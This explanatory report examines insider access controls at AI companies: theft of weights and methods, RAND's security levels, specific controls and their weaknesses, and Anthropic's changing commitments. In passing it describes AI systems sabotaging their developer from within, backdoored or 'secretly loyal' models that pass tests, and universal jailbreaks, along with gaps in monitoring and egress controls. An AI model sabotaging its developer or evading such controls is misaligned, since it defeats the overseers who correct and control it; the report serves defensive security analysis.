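# Insider access controls at AI companies and the case for and against self-regulated security

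## What can an insider at an AI company do with an advanced model?

Insider access controls are the rules and technical barriers that determine which insiders can use, copy or alter an AI company's models. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems or premises, such as an employee, a contractor, a vendor's technician or an operator at its cloud provider. The companies that build the most advanced models largely write these controls themselves and judge whether they work. This is called self-regulation. How much that judgement matters depends on what an insider could do, and so on what the company has to protect.

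### Weights, code and know-how

The most valuable thing an insider can take is the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND that much of the later literature takes as its starting point, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, or basic structure, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

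Training code is the software that turns data and computing power into weights. It draws on the company's algorithmic secrets, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better, whether they apply before, during or after training. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. Some of these methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences that an employee can pass on in conversation.

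### Why the strongest models are inside

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) applies the term to a system that already performs tasks and generates value, but only within that company. Models generally go through this stage before public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model to the public on 7 April.

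Testing accounts for part of the delay, but a company may also hold a model back because it thinks the model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it had no plan for general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Some staff at the company can still use a model withheld for this reason.

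Competition is another reason to keep an advanced model internal, since a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its maker if rivals do not have it. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would hold back the strongest model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. The sample is small and records only expectations. Companies also have a reason to release such models, because a model that nobody can buy earns no direct revenue.

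Some models are never intended for release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by a co-author of the Delaney paper, lists several types: models built for internal research or for monitoring other models, models that researchers train to misbehave to study the behaviour, and models that staff tune for dangerous capabilities to find out how bad the worst case is. It warns that companies may never test some of these for the capabilities that would trigger stronger security. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that such models can stay inside the company for as long as they are in use.

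### Using, copying and changing a model

What an insider can do with these models depends on the kind of access they have. The most common kind is use, in which the insider sends the model requests and gets answers much as a customer does, but often with fewer restrictions. For customers, the safeguards are training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to different tools, as Kwon and Casper describe. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so researchers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

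An insider can misuse the model, and Delaney and colleagues give the development of biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks as the catastrophic cases. They propose to measure the risk relative to what public models already offer. This seems right, because a malicious employee gains little from an internal model that adds little to what anyone can buy. But the comparison has to include missing safeguards as well as extra capability, so a helpful-only version of an ordinary public model could add risk even if it is no more capable. A misused model still runs on the company's machines, where the company can record the requests and cut the user off.

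An insider who copies a model's weights can run it without monitoring, retrain it to stop refusing requests, use it for their own AI research, or give it to someone else. The company cannot revoke the copy. Stealing the weights is difficult partly because they can take up terabytes, which are slow to move and comparatively easy to notice. Most jobs also don't require the ability to read the full weights, so a person may use a model all day without being able to copy it. Neither obstacle does much to protect algorithmic secrets, since, as RAND notes, an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

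Whether stealing a model's weights or a method does more harm depends on who receives them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights provide a working model immediately, without further research, whereas a stolen method can improve every later model the recipient trains. The method is that useful only to a recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group would presumably prefer the weights, while a rival company or a government with its own AI programme might prefer the method. An insider with less use for the method could still sell it to one of them.

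Changing a model is the least familiar of the three. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, keeping information secret, from integrity, keeping it free of tampering. An insider who alters a model attacks its integrity and doesn't need to steal anything. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Routine performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but subversion is harder to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, so it can pass its tests and misbehave later. A model with a "secret loyalty" would need no trigger and would covertly pursue the attacker's interests across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models they were writing about could not yet do this but that later ones might.

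Outsiders generally need inside help to tamper with the data for the later stages of training, because much of it is private. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden triggers, notes more broadly that an insider with legitimate access does not need the elaborate intrusion that an outsider would. Models also increasingly help to build their successors, so Delaney and colleagues worry that a change to one model's training could carry over into the next and compound. The evidence for these risks is weaker than the evidence for theft. The real-world case that Banerjee and Aarne describe involved an outsider who planted text in public code repositories. For insiders, they rely on laboratory demonstrations and the fact that insiders have access.

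### Who the insiders are

Malicious insiders act on a grievance, an ideology or a wish for money. Their rank affects what they can do. A junior engineer who works on training has direct access to data and weights and attracts little attention. An executive may have no hands-on role but can often override a security control or present unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because of this power, and because the people who would normally investigate an insider may report to them.

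Other insiders act for someone else. An outside party, often a foreign intelligence service, can bribe an employee, threaten the employee or their family, or train someone and help them get hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes North Korean operatives who have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Recruitment is also easier than it looks. RAND explains that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for and can fit the story to the target. They might talk about transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or about a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. A recruiter can also start extorting someone by persuading them to copy a harmless-looking file, then explaining how serious that was and threatening to report it. Some people recruited in these ways do not know that they are spying.

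Careless insiders intend no harm, but they reuse passwords, misconfigure servers, plug in USB sticks found in the car park, or say too much at conferences. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to them. The share may be even higher for algorithmic secrets, because these can leak in conversation. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked human intelligence first among the threats, and considered unguarded talk by employees a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

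A background check may catch a planted candidate, but it will not protect against an honest engineer who makes a mistake or one who develops a grievance three years after joining. Limiting what each account can access helps against all three, and also against an outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials and therefore has the same access as that employee.

### The five security levels

The usual scale for rating the protection of model weights is one that RAND published in 2024. It runs from SL1 to SL5 (SL for "security level"), and each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to withstand. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and put together a matching set of security measures for each level. The levels are cumulative,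 so a system at SL3 meets every requirement of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who act opportunistically | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
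| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND leaves them out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL2 is a respectable standard by ordinary commercial practice, but a company could meet all of its requirements and still have no adequate defense against a disgruntled researcher. SL3 covers insiders such as a disgruntled employee with senior access. An employee who works with a foreign intelligence service has that service's money and expertise, so on a natural reading of the scale, defending against them requires SL4 or SL5. Anthropic draws a similar line. Delaney and colleagues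 quote its February 2026 risk report, which places "sophisticated insiders" out of scope for ASL-3, the set of protections the company first activated in May 2025.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not tampering or misuse by people with legitimate access. Many of the same measures help with all three, but reaching SL3 does not show that a company could detect a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for integrity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in 2026. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on secrets.

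RAND offered its levels as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard, and its experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are now commonly used to describe AI security, and Google DeepMind states its recommended protections in terms of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 as of spring 2026, but this is one author's estimate and is not based on a company-by-company assessment. There is less dispute about whether companies meet SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that current best practice at AI companies does not reach it.

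### Adequate controls, and who decides

A company's controls may be adequate for some types of access and insider but not for others. For example, a company may guard its weights closely and still know little about what its staff ask of a helpful-only model.

The other question is who should decide whether the controls are adequate. At present, the companies mostly decide for themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write some practices into law. A firm can reasonably set its own standard when it is protecting only its own property, but RAND doubts that this reasoning extends to the most advanced models, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have effects far beyond the firm. A separate RAND study describes a debate over whether and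 how the US government should promote stronger security, and notes that competitive pressure complicates voluntary commitments. One argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they cannot responsibly publish much of the information needed for a sound threat assessment, and an outside body that set the standard without it would know less than the people it was judging.

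## How do controls on insider access work?

No control works against every kind of insider. A hardware key stops someone with a stolen password, but not the employee who owns the key. A cap on outgoing data may delay the theft of a copy of the weights for years, but a page of notes gets through in about a second. Companies therefore need several controls at once, and much of the detail in RAND's security levels concerns which ones to combine. The table lists the measures most directly relevant to insiders. A company at SL5 also needs everything in the other two columns.

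| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Small, capped groups; no permanent access | No phones or other digital devices near the machines | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Approval | Two people for changes to sensitive code | At least 24 hours for colleagues to object to a change | Several people for any data that leaves the isolated network |
| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, as one of three options | About 5% a year across all connections, enforced in hardware | 50 gigabytes a month in any form |
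| Monitoring | Automated alerts and manual spot checks | Logs that nobody can edit | Frequent, rigorous inspection of devices |
| Staff | Background checks for all; screening every six months for those with access | Programmes modelled on those for classified data and nuclear weapons | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior staff and those with sensitive access |

RAND's lists rest largely on the judgement of the experts it interviewed. The other detailed source, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. It concentrates on what a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Neither source measures how often a control catches an insider or how many hours of a researcher's time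 it takes, so it is clearer that controls slow researchers down than by how much.

### Keys and permissions

A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It holds a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to answer a challenge from the company's system, so a password alone isn't enough to log in. RAND recommends these keys from SL2 upwards for access to anything that touches the weights or the code around them, with a new tap required if more than about a minute has passed since the last one. The keys protect mainly against outsiders who pose as insiders, and against careless employees who type their passwords into fake login pages. They offer little protection against a malicious employee, who has their own key. Researchers lose little beyond a few interruptions.

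Least privilege limits what employees can reach after logging in to what their jobs require, for only as long as they need it. The time limit matters because people change projects and their old permissions pile up. At SL3, permissions lapse unless someone renews them, so an engineer who left the training team two years ago and has since developed a grievance should find little to steal. Least privilege gives much less protection against someone whose current job requires access to the weights.

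RAND tries to narrow even that person's access, and gives three ways to do so at SL3. A researcher can work through a service that runs or adjusts the model without showing its weights, once the security team has checked that nobody could use the service to extract them. The researcher can instead run any code on a machine that lets very little data out, or work freely in a guarded room where the computers have no network connection and nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. RAND would allow 100 people to use the output-limited machines, 50 to use the isolated room, and only 20 to copy the weights.

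These limits would disrupt much research. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), give researchers full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or move their work into the isolated room. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and research. That is plausible for researchers who only need a model's answers, but less so for those who study its internals.

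Limiting how many people can copy the weights does little good if the company has lost track of an existing copy. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers from SL2 up, and only in a few centrally managed places from SL3 up. Thiergart (2025), the director of the SL5 project, said in the conference talk *Security* that researchers' own hardware, including laptops, sometimes still held weights.

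### A second person

Multi-party approval prevents anyone from performing a sensitive action alone. If an engineer proposes a change to the code that guards the weights, the system does not apply it until a colleague approves. Each time someone needs to copy a full set of weights, for example to supply a new data centre, several people must approve the copy, including a senior figure such as the chief information security officer. A company can also build the rule into its encryption by splitting a key between two holders, so that neither part works without the other.

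Requiring a second person's approval is probably the most direct defence against a malicious insider who acts alone, and it catches honest mistakes too. It works only if the second person reads what they approve and isn't colluding with the first. NIST, the US standards agency whose catalogue of controls Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Without the 24-hour delay at SL4, an intruder who had taken over several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight. The delay gives the real employees time to notice.

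These controls make researchers wait until someone who understands the change is available. RAND acknowledges that the security review it adds at SL3 may cause a significant delay. In an emergency, even urgent repairs may be held up. The burden is easier to justify for rare operations, such as copying weights or changing the code that protects them, than for everyday experiments. It is much greater at SL5, because all work on the system requires at least two trusted people.

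### Restricting software and knowledge

Allowlisting means that a computer runs only the programs the security team has approved, whereas an ordinary computer runs anything that nobody has forbidden. RAND introduces strict allowlisting at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Every program there must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered it since approval.

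Allowlisting lets a machine run only approved software, so a careless employee can't install unsafe software and a malicious one can't run a tool written to copy weights. It is also one of the few controls that help against tampering, because it makes unapproved changes to the software detectable. It protects less against someone who misuses an approved program or can influence what is on the list.

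Allowing only reviewed code inside the enclaves may be among the most disruptive controls for researchers. Much of their work consists of writing a few lines of code, running them and changing them again. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this way of working inside the enclaves but let researchers try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so many outside components. A company would have to make a very large effort to secure them or build its own.

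Compartments restrict what people know. The company divides a sensitive project so that each team learns only its own part, and keeps the documents, code and meetings for each part separate. An employee can't give away in conversation what they never learned, which makes compartments one of the few controls that work against careless talk. They also reduce what an outside recruiter gains from any one employee. They don't stop people from leaking what they learn inside their own compartment, and a few people have to know how the parts fit together.

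Thiergart thinks compartments as strict as those in secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Researchers improve models partly by hearing what worked for other teams, and strict compartments would stop much of that. A company could still use them for the few projects where a leak would cause the greatest loss. RAND found more generally that its experts argued most about the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

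### Encrypting weights in use

Companies can encrypt weights on a disk or on their way between machines, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs, by keeping them in a walled-off area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. In RAND's version, the decryption key is created inside this area and stays there, and the area runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. The code may release the model's response but no other information about the weights.

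This control targets insiders who run machines but do not need to see what is on them, such as a cloud provider's operators and the company's own system administrators. It does not help against a user who asks the model for something harmful, because the system handles that request like any other. It also depends on the people who audit and sign the code.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production on AI chips. Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the machine's central processor when the AI chip should control it, and vendors do not claim that the commercial designs withstand physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a company has to ask for them long before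 it needs them. Under confidential computing, a researcher who only runs the model might notice little difference, but anyone who studies its inner workings would need approval for each new program that reads the weights.

### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works on model weights because they are so large. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes if each is stored in one byte. Copying all the weights out would take about 27 minutes at 1.25 gigabytes a second, the speed of a ten-gigabit network link, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

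| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes of weights | Time for one page of text (3,000 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second | About 27 minutes | A few millionths of a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 23 days | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 5% of the weights a year (about 3.2 kilobytes a second) | 20 years | About 1 second |
| 1% of the weights a year (about 0.6 kilobytes a second) | 100 years | About 5 seconds |

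A theft that takes 27 minutes may be over before anyone has read the alert. One that takes 23 days gives the security team a fair chance to notice, and one that takes 20 years is pointless because the model will be obsolete long before it finishes. Thiergart and colleagues value the cap on outbound data mainly because it holds even if all detection fails. It also applies equally to a careless employee, a spy and an outsider with stolen credentials. It covers only the connections it is applied to, so RAND combines it with bans on storage devices.

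These times somewhat overstate the protection. A compressed or partial copy of a model may still be useful, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs to copy at most a tenth of the model's size on disk. The 23 days then become at most a little over two days, and the 20 years at most two years. On that assumption, 1 megabyte a second is a weak limit for a model of this size, and a company would want a limit closer to RAND's yearly percentages.

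RAND's SL5 allowance looks oddly high beside its SL4 cap. For a 2-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes a month comes to 600 gigabytes a year, six times what the 5% cap allows. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the SL4 cap applies to continuous connections, while the SL5 allowance also includes hard drives and printed documents, and several people have to approve each removal. The SL4 cap would presumably still apply to any connection that remained at SL5.

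How much a cap disrupts work depends on what the system is for. At 3.2 kilobytes a second, all the users of a protected system together could receive roughly 500 words of plain text a second. A research group might manage with that, but a data centre that serves the public could not, unless the company divided it into many smaller protected systems. RAND records a "heated debate" about caps. Some of its experts thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing a model's output inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. They accept that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under their rules, because transfers above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

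None of this protects an algorithmic secret that fits on a page. As the right-hand column of the table shows, even the tightest cap lets the page out in seconds, and a cap tight enough to stop it would also stop the model's answers, researchers' results and every email. The cap relies on the weights being much larger than everything that has a legitimate reason to leave, which a one-page secret is not. The same problem would arise with weights if a much smaller model became dangerous enough to protect. An algorithmic secret can also leak without crossing the network, for example from a screen that other people can see, according to RAND's later report on algorithmic secrets.

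### Logs and alerts

Logging records who did what and when, and anomaly detection searches the record for unusual behaviour. An account that normally reads a few files a day and suddenly reads thousands would set off an alert. RAND's requirements get stricter with each security level (SL). At SL3, the company combines automated alerts with manual checks on a sample of activity. At SL4, the log sits on a separate network that data can enter but not leave, so nobody can edit past entries. Every communication with the protected system must also match a short list of understood behaviours, and anything else prompts an investigation.

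Logs are especially important for detecting misuse. An employee who asks an internal model for help with a cyberattack copies nothing and may break no technical rule, so most other controls don't apply. RAND therefore says that users should have no way to access sufficiently capable models without being monitored. Banerjee and Aarne also list tamper-proof logs, access controls and insider threat programmes as defences against secret changes to a model. If a backdoor is discovered months later, the company can at least use the logs to find out who changed what.

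Monitoring detects an act only after it happens, which may be too late to stop a fast theft. A patient insider whose work already involves the weights may also never look unusual. Telling employees about the monitoring, as RAND recommends, deters some thefts. Researchers lose some privacy, and the security team must handle false alarms because researchers' work involves trying new things. RAND admits that a company may be unable to monitor all its systems as closely as the ones that hold the weights.

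### Staff vetting

All of these controls leave some people with access, and companies use vetting to try to choose those people well. The company checks a candidate's identity, record and references before granting access, and repeats the check later. RAND's six-month screening at SL3 is for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests. It says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, and recommends them partly as a deterrent.

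Colleagues are more likely than a hiring check to notice a grievance that develops after someone is hired. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report what they see, but the study recorded no such warning in most of those cases, and the cases include only employees who were caught.

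Thiergart and colleagues ask more of staff than RAND does, but repeat the checks less often. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those in the most sensitive jobs are also interviewed, as are their references. Staff are checked again after 13 to 18 months, depending on the job, and monitored continuously in between. The drafters accept that a private company may not be able to vet people well enough to keep out a major state's spies. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the rule, gives companies two routes. They can enter a partnership in which the government investigates staff, which would provide the strongest assurance but may need new law, or they can run a private scheme themselves.

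Government help with vetting has become a little more likely. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists personnel vetting among the ways to assist them. The burden of vetting falls heavily on foreign staff. Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and that government clearances take too long for AI companies. According to Just Security, US officials also considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order. Such a bar would exclude some potential spies along with many of the people who build the models, and it would not reduce the risk from American insiders.

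### What sensitivity labels add

RAND's levels apply to a whole system and give less guidance on how to treat different jobs and kinds of material within one company. The SL5 project's Sensitivity Levels, or SenLs, are an attempt to fill this gap. The draft standard assigns every position a level from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights. The level determines how deeply the company vets and monitors the person in that position, and what the person must agree to.

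At SenL-1 and SenL-2, employees sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they also give notice of travel and acknowledge the two-person rule. Custodians at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and they must always do so in pairs. At least one custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

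The labels can also apply to assets. Luis Cosio, one of the drafters, posting on the forum Hacker News as luiscosio, describes a company labelling its weights, training data, test sets and software tools by sensitivity. Each label determines who may use the asset, where it may run, what the company logs and whether two people must be present. The draft standard attaches the levels to positions, but the two accounts are compatible if each job takes the level of the most sensitive asset it requires.

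The main gain is that a company can reserve its most intrusive checks for a few custodians and leave most staff with ordinary ones, which should make strict rules easier for everyone to accept. Asset labels would also extend the controls beyond the weights to things that people tend to guard less well. But somebody has to choose each label, and a training method that looks routine when a researcher first writes it down may turn out to be valuable a year later, after half the company has read it.

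### The people who control the controls

Administrators and executives are the hardest insiders to defend against because they can change the controls themselves. An administrator grants permissions and maintains the allowlist and logs, and so may be able to change a setting that would block a researcher. The company can't simply remove this power, since someone has to keep the systems running. Executives can cut the security budget, dismiss someone who objects, or instruct an administrator to make an exception.

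The best technical protection against a rogue administrator is to build the most important limits into hardware, so that nobody can change them through software. A cable with limited capacity enforces an egress cap whatever the software settings are, and a one-way connection protects the log from the people who run the network. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep their memory hidden from the rest of the machine, even from someone with full administrative rights over it. To get around any of these limits, a person would have to replace equipment in a guarded building, which is slower and more visible than changing a setting. RAND also says that administrators' tools must not include a way to skip the two-person rule, and at SL4 it adds monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, though a few people must still know about them and run them.

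Hardware does less to constrain executives, who decide what the company buys and whom it employs. RAND's measures here are mostly organisational. At SL4 the security team can veto product and network decisions, although the veto lasts only as long as the leadership respects it. The company also vets its investors for anyone who might press it to weaken security. Staff have instructions for reporting suspected improper access outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. This outside channel is the most useful of these measures because it's the only one the suspect cannot close.

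It is also hard to tell from outside who holds this power. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company governs its internal models. The documents describe access controls and allowlists in some detail but do not name who writes the policies behind them. Reviewers check each code change separately, and the researchers found no published mechanism for noticing when many small, reasonable changes have added up to a much looser policy. The paper stresses that companies may have someone in charge of this whom they have not disclosed.

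The SL5 draft uses the US government's building standards for rooms that hold top-level secrets. The government would send its own official to accredit such a room, but under the draft the company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies it. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance".

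## What have the companies committed to?

AI companies publish most of their promises about insider access in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections the company will apply. Some of these promises are commitments, which the company says it will keep whatever its rivals do. Others are goals, which it will try to reach, usually by a stated date. The weakest are recommendations, steps the company thinks every developer should take but doesn't promise to take alone. Anthropic's current policy contains all three. OpenAI mostly describes controls that it says it already has.

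### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

Until 2026, Anthropic's main security commitment was the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in effect from 31 March 2025, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. A model needed ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard in time, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those also failed on the security side, it would delete the model's weights. The standard's scope therefore mattered a lot, because a narrower standard was easier to meet and failing to meet it could mean losing an expensive model.

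The main text of the standard covered "internal employees", and a footnote specified which ones. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff who work for a government or act under pressure from one. The footnote in version 2.2, which followed six weeks later on 14 May, covered fewer people. In it, Anthropic promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

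The number of insiders the amended standard leaves out depends on the word "sophisticated", which Anthropic defines by access rather than skill. A basic risk comes from an insider who has no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated risk comes from one who has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer who can request access is therefore a sophisticated risk even with little hacking skill, and a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no access is a basic one. The amended standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal a model.

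This exclusion makes ASL-3 weaker on insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers employees with that kind of access. Anthropic may still have controls on these people, but it can declare the standard met without showing that the controls would stop them. The company said it would strengthen these protections as it prepared for higher security levels, but the exclusion was still in force in February 2026.

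Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). On weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so it thought they added little to the risk. On AI research, it worried that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which they could do without stealing weights.

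The argument about weapons is reasonable on likelihood, since thousands of outsiders look for jailbreaks and only a few employees can reach the weights. It is weaker on consequences, because one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this afterwards as it can fix a jailbreak. The small number of employees with access is reassuring only if the company has good reason to trust each of them or good controls on what they can do.

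The timing also drew attention to what Anthropic (2026) calls a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in the same month, to Claude Opus 4, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The timing could mean that Anthropic had found it could not meet the earlier wording, or that its security team had read the footnote closely for the first time because it was about to matter. The change was short, but it removed the most dangerous group of insiders from the standard.

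### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic published its most specific account of its controls on staff in October 2024, before either footnote, when it listed the measures it planned for ASL-3. It would end permanent high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access only after a hardware-key prompt, a stated justification and another employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Clearance levels would restrict who could see training techniques as well as models, and the security team would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The company would also hire outside specialists to simulate attacks by insiders.

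These are largely the controls that RAND recommends. However, Anthropic called its descriptions "non-binding", so the list is useful evidence of what the company thought good security looked like in 2024, but not a set of promises. Anthropic said that many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which ones.

The binding text became less specific over the same period. In version 2.0, also from October 2024, Anthropic replaced detailed security requirements with the goal of protecting weights from theft by most attackers. It rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. For future models, the policy now calls for a developer to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and Anthropic says it has found lists of specific controls "overly rigid".

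As attackers adapt and security teams learn, a company that has promised a particular control may keep paying for it after a better one becomes available. But it is much easier to check whether a company requires two approvals than whether it has a strong argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself "what is a good argument". He concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about which models it releases.

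On security, that conclusion is too strong. Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections, and it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must keep to its descriptions of protections in these reports or disclose any notable change. This commitment is real but procedural, because Anthropic can weaken a control on staff as long as it says so later. The company need only make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

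### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It sets out Anthropic's plans alongside its recommendations for the industry. The table shows the parts on security and internal access.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
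| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Commit serious sabotage inside an organisation that relies on it | Report on monitoring and the level of risk | Internal compartments, restrictions and code review |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Log all critical development work and research extreme forms of security | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on every insider |

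The last row has the strongest language on insiders of any version discussed here. It applies once Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or once AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. At that point, Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. A developer would probably need an internal usage policy, along with compartments, controls or monitoring to stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

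Under the recommendation, developers should account for two problems that RAND's levels leave out: internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and unauthorized changes to a model. It also covers the people whom version 2.2 excluded from ASL-3. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally. A commitment to follow this one would have been a much stronger promise than anything in the earlier versions.

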